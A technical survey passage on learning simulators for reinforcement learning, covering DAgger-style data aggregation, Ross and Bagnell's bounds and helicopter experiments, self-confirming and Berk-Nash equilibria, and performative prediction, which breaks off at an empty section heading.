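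Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A learner trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap collected per round, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no example of getting unstuck.

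The proof uses a branch of theory called online learning. In each round $i$ the learner commits to a choice $x_i$ and only then finds out the loss function $\ell_i$ by which that round is scored. The losses may change from round to round in any way, even adversarially. The learner's average regret is the difference between its own average loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(x_i)\;-\;\min_x \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(x).$$

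A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret falls to zero as $N$ grows. Its losses can still be high if every fixed choice would have had high losses too.

The simplest candidate is to follow the leader, which means making the choice that would have done best over all the rounds so far. If the task is to guess a number each day and the loss is the squared error, the leader is the mean of the earlier numbers, and the average regret shrinks at a rate close to $1/N$. Following the leader can fail for other losses. Suppose two weather forecasters are right on alternate days. Someone who always trusts the one with the better record, and is unlucky with ties, is wrong every day. Trusting either one throughout would have worked half the time, so the average regret stays at one half.

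DAgger is follow the leader, where each choice is a policy and its loss is measured on the situations that policy leads to. The learner has to choose the policy before seeing those situations, as online learning assumes.

### The algorithm for a learned simulator

To turn DAgger into a method for learning simulators, Ross and Bagnell replace the expert's answers with the environment's. The simulator has to predict which state follows a given state and action, and the real environment supplies the correct answer whenever an agent acts in it. No expert needs to stand by to label the learner's mistakes. The method does need an exploration distribution $\nu$, a fixed source of situations and actions that does not depend on the current policy. It might come from an expert's demonstrations, from a desired trajectory, or from an existing policy with some random actions mixed in. The loop then runs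 as follows:

1. Start with any simulator in the class and compute a policy in it.
2. Collect a batch of real transitions. For each one, toss a coin. On heads, take a state and action from $\nu$. On tails, run the current policy from the start, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and keep only the last transition.
3. Add the batch to all earlier data.
4. Fit the simulator to the whole pool.
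5. Compute a good policy in the new simulator, and go back to step 2.

Stopping each run at random makes the kept transitions follow the policy's discounted state-action distribution $d^\pi$, which appears in the simulation lemma. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a run lasts ten steps on average.

The equal split matters when no simulator in the class is exactly right, because the fit then depends mostly on whichever data makes up most of the pool. If exploration data were only a small fraction of the pool, the fit could lose accuracy on that data to slightly reduce error on the learned policies' own data, and the loop could settle on a mediocre policy.

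Step 4 again uses follow the leader, but any other no-regret algorithm would also work. The L1 distance between real and predicted probabilities cannot be computed from data, because a recording contains only the state that followed, not the probabilities of all the states that might have. Ross and Bagnell therefore fit the simulator by maximum likelihood, which gives the recorded outcomes as high a probability as possible. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The average L1 error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so this bound guarantees an average L1 error of at most 0.01 only when the KL divergence is 0.00005 or less.

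### Why the learned policy's coverage ratio vanishes

The bound for a simulator trained once contained two coverage ratios, one for the comparison policy $\pi'$ and one for the learned policy, which the developers cannot know in advance. The loop removes the second. To see how, take the policy $\pi_i$ that round $i$ computes in simulator $\hat T_i$. By the simulation lemma, its real cost exceeds that of $\pi'$ by at most

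$$\epsilon_{\text{opt},i} + \frac H2\Big(\text{error of }\hat T_i\text{ under }d^{\pi_i} + \text{error of }\hat T_i\text{ under }d^{\pi'}\Big),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{opt},i}$ is the disadvantage of $\pi_i$ inside its own simulator. The first error needs no conversion, because half of the round's new data come from $\pi_i$ itself. The second is at most $C_{\pi'}$ times the error on the exploration data, with $C_{\pi'}$ now the largest value of $d^{\pi'}/\nu$. This ratio is never below 1, so the sum in the bracket is at most $2C_{\pi'}$ times the simulator's average error on the round's data as a whole.

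Averaging over the rounds gives a bound on the mean real cost of all the policies. The no-regret property then replaces the errors of the successive simulators with the error of the best single simulator in hindsight. The result is Theorem 4.1 of Ross and Bagnell:

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\bar\pi)\le J(\pi')+\bar\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+C_{\pi'}\,H\,\big(\bar\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\bar\epsilon_{\text{regret}}\big).$$

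Here $\hat\pi$ is the best policy the loop produced. The mixed policy $\bar\pi$ picks one of the loop's policies at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The term $\bar\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the smallest average error any single simulator in the class achieves on the data from all rounds, and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the average regret, which tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

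In the earlier numerical example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 90$, a comparison ratio of 2 and an error of 0.01, the one-off bound was 23.4 out of a possible total cost of 10, and so guaranteed nothing. With the same figures and successful planning, the loop's bound is

$$2\times 90\times 0.01 = 1.8.$$

But the 0.01 is now harder to meet, because it has to hold on data that the learned policies helped to collect. In that example the simulator's error was 0.5 where the learned policy went. The first round of the loop would reveal this. Half of its data would have an error of 0.5 and half an error of 0.01, so the average would be about 0.26 and the bound for that round alone would be useless. If refitting then lowers the error to 0.01 for the next 99 rounds, the average over all 100 is about 0.012 and the bound is about 2.2. One bad round therefore has little effect on the bound over a long run,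 but the bound stays high if the error persists.

### A good policy, or no model that fits

The theorem guarantees that, with enough rounds and successful planning, either the loop finds a policy that does well compared with any policy the exploration data cover, or no simulator in the class has a low error on the pooled data. In the second case, the developers need a better class of simulators. Training the simulator only once allows a third outcome, in which it fits its data well but still produces a bad policy.

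In the example of the road, the ledge and the pit, whether the loop succeeds depends on the class of simulators. The one-off simulator predicted no falls from the ledge, so the policy stayed there, at a real cost of about 4.3 instead of 0.5. In the loop, half of the new data come from that policy and include its falls. A stochastic simulator will learn that one in ten attempts to stay on the ledge ends in the pit, and the next policy will avoid the ledge. If the class contains only deterministic simulators, the one without falls still fits best, and the loop repeats the mistake in every round. But the simulator's average error is now about 0.05 on the pooled data, compared with 0.0006 on the original recordings. Multiplied by $H = 90$, the new error allows for an excess cost of 4.3 or more, and the actual excess is 3.8.

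In practice it can be hard to tell which of the two cases has occurred. The log-likelihood loss has a minimum set by the environment's randomness. This minimum is usually unknown, so a high loss may come from an inadequate class of simulators or from randomness that no simulator could predict.

The theorem also assumes exact averages, which would take unlimited data in every round. For finite data, Ross and Bagnell work out the case of $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, with a simulator that simply counts outcomes. To bring the error term down to a multiple of $\epsilon$, the number of real samples must grow in proportion to

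$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the numerator alone is ten million. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples required by 10,000, compared with a million for R-max, a well-known exploration algorithm. For a more restricted class of simulators, the number of samples depends on the complexity of the class, not on the size of the environment. This makes the method conceivable for a helicopter or a robot, which has too many states to count.

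### When the data are right but the fit or the plan is not

The first condition requires that the class contain a good simulator and that the fitting method find it. The theorem measures these separately, as $\bar\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a case where the fitting method seems to have failed. A language model wrote the simulators as programs, and a repair procedure modelled on DAgger gave it the true outcomes for states that the current policy had visited. The language model still failed to learn a rare rule of the environment, although the examples contained enough information to reveal it. The paper concludes that the language model couldn't infer the rule, and rules out a mismatch between training and test data as the cause. A program could presumably express the rule, so a good simulator existed.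 The theorem doesn't apply to a language model that rewrites code from examples, because its regret has no proven bound.

Most standard fitting methods have the same problem to some degree. Their guarantees apply to new data of the same kind as the old, but regret depends on the next round's data, which come from a different policy. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) shows that the outputs of any good offline fitting method also satisfy an online guarantee, with no change to the method, if the environment has a property called coverability. An environment has this property if some single distribution, known or not, covers every policy in the class with a small coverage ratio. Known examples include environments whose rich observations, such as camera images, reflect a small number of underlying states.

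Planning can fail too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that starts with a random sequence of actions and improves it by gradient descent through the simulator until the predicted final state is close to the goal. The plans looked good in the simulator but failed in the environment. On a maze task, a slower planner that samples many action sequences and keeps the better ones showed almost no such gap with the same simulator.

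The researchers tried a direct adaptation of DAgger. They executed the planner's action sequences in the true environment, added the resulting trajectories to the data and continued training. This did not improve gradient-based planning. Their analysis suggests that the cause is the shape of the planning objective, which has many poor local minima and flat stretches. On a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the added trajectories hardly changed the objective's shape. A second method smoothed the objective by training the simulator on small perturbations of the recorded states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. Gradient-based planning with this simulator matched or beat the sampling planner in a tenth of the time.

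This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a good policy only if $\bar\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is small, but it shows that this condition is a real restriction for neural simulators. The linear models that Ross and Bagnell used in their tests are much easier to plan with. Planning again in every round also takes a lot of computation, although they point out that the simulator often changes little between rounds, so the search can start from the previous policy and run for only a few steps.

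### How much does the exploration distribution have to cover?

The ideal $\nu$ is the state-action distribution of a near-optimal policy. If a good policy depends on a manoeuvre that $\nu$ never includes, $C_{\pi'}$ is infinite for that policy and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will match it. The guarantee still holds against every policy that $\nu$ covers well. A developer with recordings of a mediocre driver can expect to do about as well as that driver, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything better.

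Without $\nu$, the learned policies' own data are not always enough. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example in which a simulator is accurate wherever its own policy goes but wrong about the value of a better policy. The agent then has no reason to switch, so its own data never correct the error.

Suwandi also shows that the largest coverage ratio is a needlessly harsh measure. It becomes infinite as soon as a policy has any chance, however small, of reaching a situation that the data lack. His bound sets a threshold $c$ and separates the well-covered situations from the rest. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most

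$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}},$$

where $\delta(c)$ is the probability that the policy enters a situation with a coverage ratio above $c$, and $\eta$ is the simulator's excess prediction loss per run, in bits, on the data-collecting policy. Suppose 2% of runs enter such a situation at a threshold of 50, and $\eta$ is 0.0001. The error is then at most about 0.06, even if some of those situations never occur in the data at all. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped. Because a fixed policy collects all the data in this setting, the comparison of two policies again requires good coverage of both, as in the one-off bound.

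The existence of a good exploration distribution is also not enough if the learner doesn't have access to it. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for methods that search a class of policies directly, without a simulator. These methods can need impractically many samples even when the environment has a low coverability coefficient and they can query the outcome of any action in any state. The theorem doesn't cover methods that fit a simulator, but it is a reason to take seriously Ross and Bagnell's assumption that the learner has access to $\nu$, not just that $\nu$ exists.

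An algorithm can also construct its own exploration data. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) develops a model-based method that searches for policies that together cover the environment well. Its guarantee requires realizability, meaning that the model class contains the true model. Developers can therefore do without a ready-made $\nu$ if they are confident that their class of simulators contains the true model, or tolerate an imperfect class if they have a good $\nu$.

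Less is known about learning with both an imperfect class and limited coverage. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses coverability to study online learning with an imperfect class, but that class contains value functions, which predict future reward directly, rather than simulators. For learning from fixed data, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this combination among the hardest open problems. The two difficulties interact, because errors in the class change which states need covering, and poor coverage makes those errors more harmful. The Ross and Bagnell bound reflects this only crudely, by multiplying $C_{\pi'}$ and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{model}}$.

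### Which of the loop's policies is good?

The theorem covers the best policy in the sequence and the random mixture of all the policies, but neither is ideal to deploy. Finding the best policy requires further trials in the real environment to test the candidates. The mixture needs no such trials, but it will sometimes select a poor policy from the early rounds.

The natural choice is the last policy, whose simulator had the most data. For this policy Ross and Bagnell have a guarantee only if the successive policies end up visiting much the same states and actions. If their distributions all eventually stay within an L1 distance $\epsilon^*$ of some fixed distribution, then in the long run the last policy costs at most

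$$\frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon^*$$

more than the mixture. For costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a distance of 0.05 allows an extra cost of 0.5 out of 10. They do not prove that the policies always settle in this way. A small change in the simulator can switch the optimal route from one side of an obstacle to the other, and the new data may then switch it back.

This worry proved justified in imitation learning. In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Cheng and Boots (2018) showed that, contrary to common belief, a family of methods built on DAgger's data aggregation does not always produce a convergent sequence of improving policies. They identified a stability condition that determines whether the sequence converges, and showed that regularisation, an added penalty in the training objective, can stabilise it. The developer then doesn't have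 to search the sequence for the best policy. No such result is available for the simulator loop, so testing the last few policies before choosing one is a sensible precaution.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. A flight simulator from Abbeel and Ng (2005) stood in for the real environment. The learned simulators were linear, each predicting the next state as a weighted sum of the current state and controls, plus corrections around the desired path. The two tasks were hovering under strong random forces and flying the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis at a fixed speed and distance with its nose pointing inwards.

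In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one step late. The next state then depended on the previous control as well as the current state, so no simulator in the class could be exactly right. This version tests the claim that the loop still works with such a class.

The loop and one-off training each used three exploration distributions. The first added small random disturbances to states and controls along the desired path, the second came from an expert controller, and the third came from the same controller with noise in its commands. For hovering, all methods collected 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. For the funnel, they collected 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

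The loop outperformed one-off training in all three tests with every exploration distribution. In each hovering test, one-off training did well with only one of the three distributions, while the loop did well with all of them, given enough rounds. This is useful because a developer can't know beforehand which source of data will suit the task. In hovering, the loop's policy became better than the expert. The expert's controller came from a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover state, but disturbances often pushed the helicopter far from that state. The loop fitted its linear simulator to the states the helicopter visited.

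The third method in the comparison was a loop that Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2005. It also alternates between collecting data with the current policy and refitting the model to all the data so far, but it uses expert data only in the first round. When the model class contains the true model, this loop provably finds a policy as good as the expert, at least for environments with finitely many states or with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. On the helicopter, it improved on the first policy and then stopped improving. The improvement was slight in the funnel.

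Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the lack of expert data after the first round. If every round adds the same amount of data, expert data make up half the pool after two rounds and 1% after 100. Since no linear simulator can be right everywhere, the fit comes to depend almost entirely on the states that the learned policies already visit. The simulator may then remain wrong about better behaviour that those policies never try. In the theory of learning, a simulator with this flaw is called a self-confirming model.

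The tests measured the current round's policy, so they also support the hope that the last policy is usually good enough. However, they covered only one domain, used linear simulators, for which good planning methods exist, and had better exploration data than most new tasks offer.

### Improving a lower bound step by step

Other researchers have looked for guarantees that need no exploration distribution. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, maximise a cautious estimate of the real return. From here on, $J$ again stands for return, so higher is better. They subtract from the simulated return a penalty $D$ that is at least as large as the simulator's possible overestimate:

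$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi)-D_{\pi_k}(\hat T,\pi)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ close to }\pi_k.$$

We must be able to estimate the penalty from real runs of the last policy $\pi_k$, and it must be zero if the simulator is exactly right. It is valid only near $\pi_k$, because data from one policy provide little information about the states that a very different policy would reach. In each round, the method chooses a new policy and a new simulator together to maximise the right-hand side, while keeping the policy close to $\pi_k$.

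The proof that the real return never falls takes two steps:

$$J(\pi_{k+1})\;\ge\;\hat J_{k+1}(\pi_{k+1})-D_{\pi_k}(\hat T_{k+1},\pi_{k+1})\;\ge\;J(\pi_k).$$

The first inequality is the lower bound. The second holds because the method chose the highest-scoring pair of policy and model, and one of the available pairs was the old policy with the true model, which scores exactly $J(\pi_k)$ because its penalty is zero. This step fails if the model class doesn't contain the true model. If the class does contain it, every round is at least as good as the one before, which Ross and Bagnell cannot guarantee. But the sequence converges only to a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves, so the method will not find a much better policy if reaching it means going through worse ones.

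The theorem doesn't apply to SLBO, the algorithm Luo and colleagues tested. SLBO leaves out the constraint on how far the policy may move, and it doesn't adjust the simulator to raise the predicted return, because doing so tended to make training unstable. They did keep one idea from the theory, which was to train on the size of the prediction error instead of its square. On five simulated locomotion tasks, SLBO with one million real steps matched or beat eight million steps of TRPO, a standard method that doesn't use a simulator. Training on the squared error gave significantly worse results on four of the five tasks. Luo and colleagues credit much of SLBO's success to alternating small updates of the simulator and the policy within each round, which seemed to keep the policy from fitting itself to the errors of any one version of the simulator.

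### One objective for simulator and policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, start from a different complaint. Most loops train the simulator to predict accurately and the policy to collect reward, so a more accurate simulator may yield a worse policy. They train both on a single quantity, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return:

$$\log J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\hat T,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\left((1-\gamma)\log\frac{r_t}{1-\gamma}+\log\frac{T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right)\right].$$

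The average is over imagined rollouts, and rewards must be positive. The second logarithm is negative wherever the simulator makes an outcome more likely than it is in reality. If a jump succeeds 9% of the time in reality and 90% in the simulator, each simulated success lowers the policy's score by $\log 10$, or about 2.3 points. Unlike the bound of Luo and colleagues, this one holds for every policy and every simulator, however inaccurate. But it can be loose, so the policy that maximises it may not be the best one in reality.

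The simulator that maximises the bound is optimistic by design, because it makes each run more likely in proportion to its return. If two runs with returns of 3 and 1 are equally likely in reality, it generates the first 75% of the time. The penalty offsets this optimism, so the estimate as a whole doesn't exceed the real return. In a small grid world, the learned simulator skewed the random disturbances towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one trained with the exact model. In another grid world, the researchers made the simulator too coarse to represent obstacles properly. The penalty kept the agent away from places where the simulator was wrong, and without it the agent tried to walk through a wall.

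The true probabilities $T$ in the formula are unknown, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier, a network trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones. The bound is guaranteed only if this classifier is ideal. The penalty also discourages the policy from going where the simulator is inaccurate, which is where new real data would help most. On continuous control tasks the penalty made the results worse, so the researchers dropped it from the policy's objective and kept only the new way of training the simulator. This version performed about as well as MBPO, a leading method with an ordinary simulator, on three locomotion tasks. It performed better than MBPO on four tasks with a robotic hand, where contact makes the dynamics hard to predict. Without the penalty, however, the policy no longer maximises a lower bound on its real return.

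## How can the loop settle on a wrong model and never find out?

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes every morning. Route A takes 5 minutes, and the agent's model predicts this correctly. Route B takes 4 minutes, but the model predicts 10. The agent therefore takes A. The trip takes 5 minutes, as predicted, so refitting the model to the new data changes nothing. The agent loses a minute on every trip for as long as it runs, even though its prediction error on these trips is always zero.

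Now suppose the error is reversed, and B costs 6 but the model predicts 2. The agent takes B, observes the cost of 6, refits the model and goes back to A the next morning, so the mistake adds a cost of 1 only once.

The loop tests whichever option looks best in the simulator. If an error makes an option look better than it is, the agent tries that option and collects data that contradict the error. Ross and Bagnell see the attraction of such options as a danger in one-off training, but in a loop it also exposes the errors. The agent stays away from an option that an error makes look worse, so it never collects the data that would correct the model. This does harm when the option is actually better than the current one. In the example of the two routes, that happens when B really costs less than 5 but the model predicts more than 5.

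This asymmetry is clearest when one trial reveals the true cost. With noise, the trials themselves can make an option look worse than it is. Suppose B costs 3 with probability 3/4 and 7 with probability 1/4, so that it still averages 4. The agent starts out optimistic about B, estimates its cost by the average of its own trips, and leaves for good once that average exceeds 5. The probability that it eventually leaves is 1/3. Most of that chance comes from the first trip, which costs 7 with probability 1/4.

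Generalisation between states can weaken or strengthen the asymmetry. A model that predicts travel time from distance alone learns a time per kilometre on route A and applies it to B. If A is 5 km long and B is 4 km, trips on A correct the estimate for B even if the agent never takes B. If B is an 8 km motorway, the same model predicts that B is slower than A, so the agent never takes it and never finds out how fast it is. An optimistic error can also persist after the agent encounters contrary evidence, if the model class can't represent the correction. The deterministic simulators in the example of the road and the ledge kept predicting no falls, however often the agent fell.

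### Learning that stops too early

An agent that values information properly may still never try route B. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) describes a seller who repeatedly chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. The seller updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, discounts future income, and follows the best possible policy, which accounts for what it will learn from each sale or refusal. Even so, there is a positive probability that the seller settles forever on a price that is not the best, which economists call incomplete learning.

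The two routes show why. Let the agent give probability $p$ to B costing 4 and $1-p$ to B costing 10, and let one trip settle the question. Trying B costs 5 more than A if B is bad. If B is good, it saves 1 now and 1 on every later trip, which with discount factor $\gamma$ is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The trial is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma} > 5(1-p).$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ this requires $p$ above one third, and for $\gamma = 0.99$ above about 5%. An agent with $p = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ is right, given its beliefs, never to try B, so if B actually costs 4, the agent will never find out.

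Most refinement loops don't weigh the value of information at all. They fit a simulator and then plan as though it were exact. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, analysed this kind of loop in its simplest form. The transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter $\alpha$ from a finite set, and for each possible value the designer has fixed a control law $\phi(\alpha)$ in advance. At every step the controller computes the maximum likelihood estimate of $\alpha$ from its data so far and applies the matching law. If the true value $\alpha_0$ is in the set, the estimates converge to some $\alpha^*$ for which

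$$T_{\alpha^*}\big(s'\mid s,\phi(\alpha^*)\big) = T_{\alpha_0}\big(s'\mid s,\phi(\alpha^*)\big)\quad\text{for all } s, s'.$$

So in the limit, the model correctly predicts what happens under the control law in use, but $\alpha^*$ need not equal $\alpha_0$.

Suppose a heater has a low and a high setting, and the model of it has one unknown parameter, which is either 1 or 2. If the parameter is 1, the room is warm in the next hour with probability 0.5 on low and 0.7 on high. If it is 2, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9. The extra fuel for the high setting is worth 0.3 of a warm hour, so the controller uses low when its estimate is 1 and high when its estimate is 2. The true value is 2. The controller starts on high, and the first hour is cold, which has a probability of 0.1. A cold hour on high is three times as likely if the parameter is 1, so the estimate becomes 1 and the controller switches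 to low. On low, the probability of a warm room is 0.5 for both values, so each new hour multiplies both likelihoods by the same number and the estimate never changes again.

The model class contained the true model here, and the fit was the best possible at every step. The loop only needed to try the high setting again, and Ross and Bagnell's half-and-half data mix would have made it do so if the exploration half included that setting.

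### Self-confirming models

Game theory calls the resting point of such a process a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be false about moves that never occur. If the same game is played repeatedly in this way, no player ever observes anything that contradicts a belief. The paper characterises how such an equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium, in which every strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, and gives conditions under which the two correspond.

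For a single agent, the environment takes the place of the other players. Writing $J$ for cost, a simulator $\hat T$ and its policy $\pi$ are in this position if

$$\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)=T(\cdot\mid s,a)\ \text{ wherever } d^{\pi}(s,a)>0, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi)\le \hat J(\pi')\ \text{ for every } \pi'.$$

If the simulator is also wrong about something the policy never tries, it is a self-confirming model. The wrong belief may be harmless (B might cost 7 where the model predicts 10), but the agent can't tell from its own data whether it is. If the agent always takes A, it records the same data whether B costs 4 or 10. No test on that data, including a test on held-back data, can distinguish these cases, and collecting more of it doesn't help. The evidence has to come from different behaviour or from prior knowledge about roads.

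Abbeel and Ng prove that their loop matches the expert in the realizable setting. This does not rule out a self-confirming model, because a loop that matches the expert could still have a model that underrates a better policy.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untried behaviour "superstitions". They argue that such beliefs also underlie the Lucas critique, the warning in economics that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another. A government that changes its policy because of such a belief soon gets data on the new policy, much like the agent that tried the route its model overrated. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the belief is instead the reason for not changing anything, so no such data arrives.

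Patience helps to some extent if the agent plans its experiments. According to Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), false beliefs about untried moves matter more for impatient players, since very patient ones experiment enough to rule out outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. In the route calculation, the threshold for $p$ similarly falls towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But raising the discount factor of an agent that treats its simulator as exact gives it no new reason to try B.

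### When no model in the class is right

A self-confirming model is at least correct about what its policy encounters. In the agnostic setting even that may be out of reach, and the loop can come to rest on a model that is wrong about its own data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe these resting points. Each player has a set of possible models, indexed by $\theta$, that may not include the truth. For a single agent, the misfit of a model is

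$$K(\pi,\theta)=\sum_{s,a} p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $p(s)$ is the frequency of situation $s$, $Q$ gives the true probabilities of the outcomes and $Q_\theta$ the model's. The policy appears in the weights, so a different policy may have a different best-fitting model. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a policy that is optimal for a belief held entirely on models that minimise this misfit under the same policy.

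Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists, given finitely many situations, actions and outcomes, a compact set of parameters, and models that vary continuously with the parameter. They also require that for any model that rules out a possible event, there are models close to it that don't. Their main result is that if the behaviour of players who update by Bayes' rule and act optimally converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, though it need not converge. When the class contains the truth and the data single out one model for all actions, this is a Nash equilibrium, which for one agent means optimal behaviour. If the data don't determine what untried actions would do, it is a self-confirming equilibrium, provided the class still contains the truth.

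One of their examples is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales follow a straight line $a-bx$ in the price $x$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points has $a=42$ and $b=4$, both outside these ranges. If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is $a=40$, $b=3$. This line predicts sales correctly at the low price but predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would bring in 100, so the monopolist switches to 10. If the monopolist always charges 10, every line that fits predicts more revenue at the low price, so the monopolist switches back to 2.

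The monopolist can't settle on either price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that $a=40$ and $b=10/3$. Both prices then appear to bring in 66.7, and a loop that refits to all its data would stay close to this mixture. The belief is wrong about sales at both prices, even though the monopolist keeps trying both. Exploration corrects a self-confirming model, but it doesn't fix the error when the model class is too narrow.

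Data on every action can even support a false causal belief. In another of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then sees the next. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. But the instructor doesn't allow for regression to the mean and mostly criticises poor performances, which tend to come before better ones. Among the models the instructor considers, the one that fits best has criticism helping and praise hurting, so the instructor becomes more critical than is warranted. The policy determines which cases appear under each action, and none of the models the instructor considers can separate that selection from an effect of the action.

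A wrong model class can still lead to good behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker under a progressive tax who mistakenly thinks that the rate on each extra unit of income is constant. If the worker models the tax as a straight line with a free intercept, the line's slope in equilibrium equals the true average rate on extra income at the chosen effort, and that effort is optimal. If the model forces the line through zero, the worker mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on extra income and works too much. Similarly, a simulator that is wrong overall can support a good policy if it is right about the comparisons the policy depends on.

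These results assume that situations arise independently of earlier actions. In a game or on a robot, each action helps determine the next state, so the theorems don't apply directly to the refinement loop. The best fit still depends on the policy, however.

### Loops that never settle

The monopolist's best model changes whenever its behaviour does. The theory of performative prediction studies this feedback in a more general form, for models whose deployment changes the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and thereby makes default more likely. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining then means fitting each model to the data its predecessor produced:

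$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_k)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

In the simplest case, the model is a single number $\theta$, its prediction of an average. Suppose deploying $\theta$ moves the true average to $1+\varepsilon\theta$. With squared error, refitting sets the next prediction to that new average, so $\theta_{k+1}=1+\varepsilon\theta_k$. Starting from 0 with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2, where prediction and outcome agree. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, they are 1, 2.5 and 4.75, growing without limit. This case also has a stable point, at $-2$, but each refit multiplies the distance from it by 1.5.

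The general condition of Perdomo and colleagues has three ingredients. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. They measure this by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The strong convexity $m$ is the least curvature of the loss in the parameters. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/m$. If

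$$\varepsilon<\frac{m}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single stable point, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. For squared error on a single number $m=\beta$, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon<1$, as in the worked case. Perdomo and colleagues show by counterexample that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing.

The loop can also cycle. Suppose a model gives a forecast between 0 and 1 of whether a road will be jammed, and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is at least one half and crowd onto it otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. No single forecast is stable, but a mixture of forecasts can be. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that online learning algorithms lead to stable mixtures of models no matter how deploying a model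 changes the data. These mixtures resemble the random mixture of policies in Ross and Bagnell's theorem.

A stable model may not have the lowest loss after deployment. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The chance of heads is $\tfrac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)x$, where $x$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The stable choice is $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the loss is lowest at $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and $x=1$, the stable model predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time. The best model predicts 83% and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its prediction is slightly wrong, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. The gap is small if the feedback is weak, because the distance between a stable point and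 an optimum is at most $2L\varepsilon/m$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

### How far does the analogy with simulators hold?

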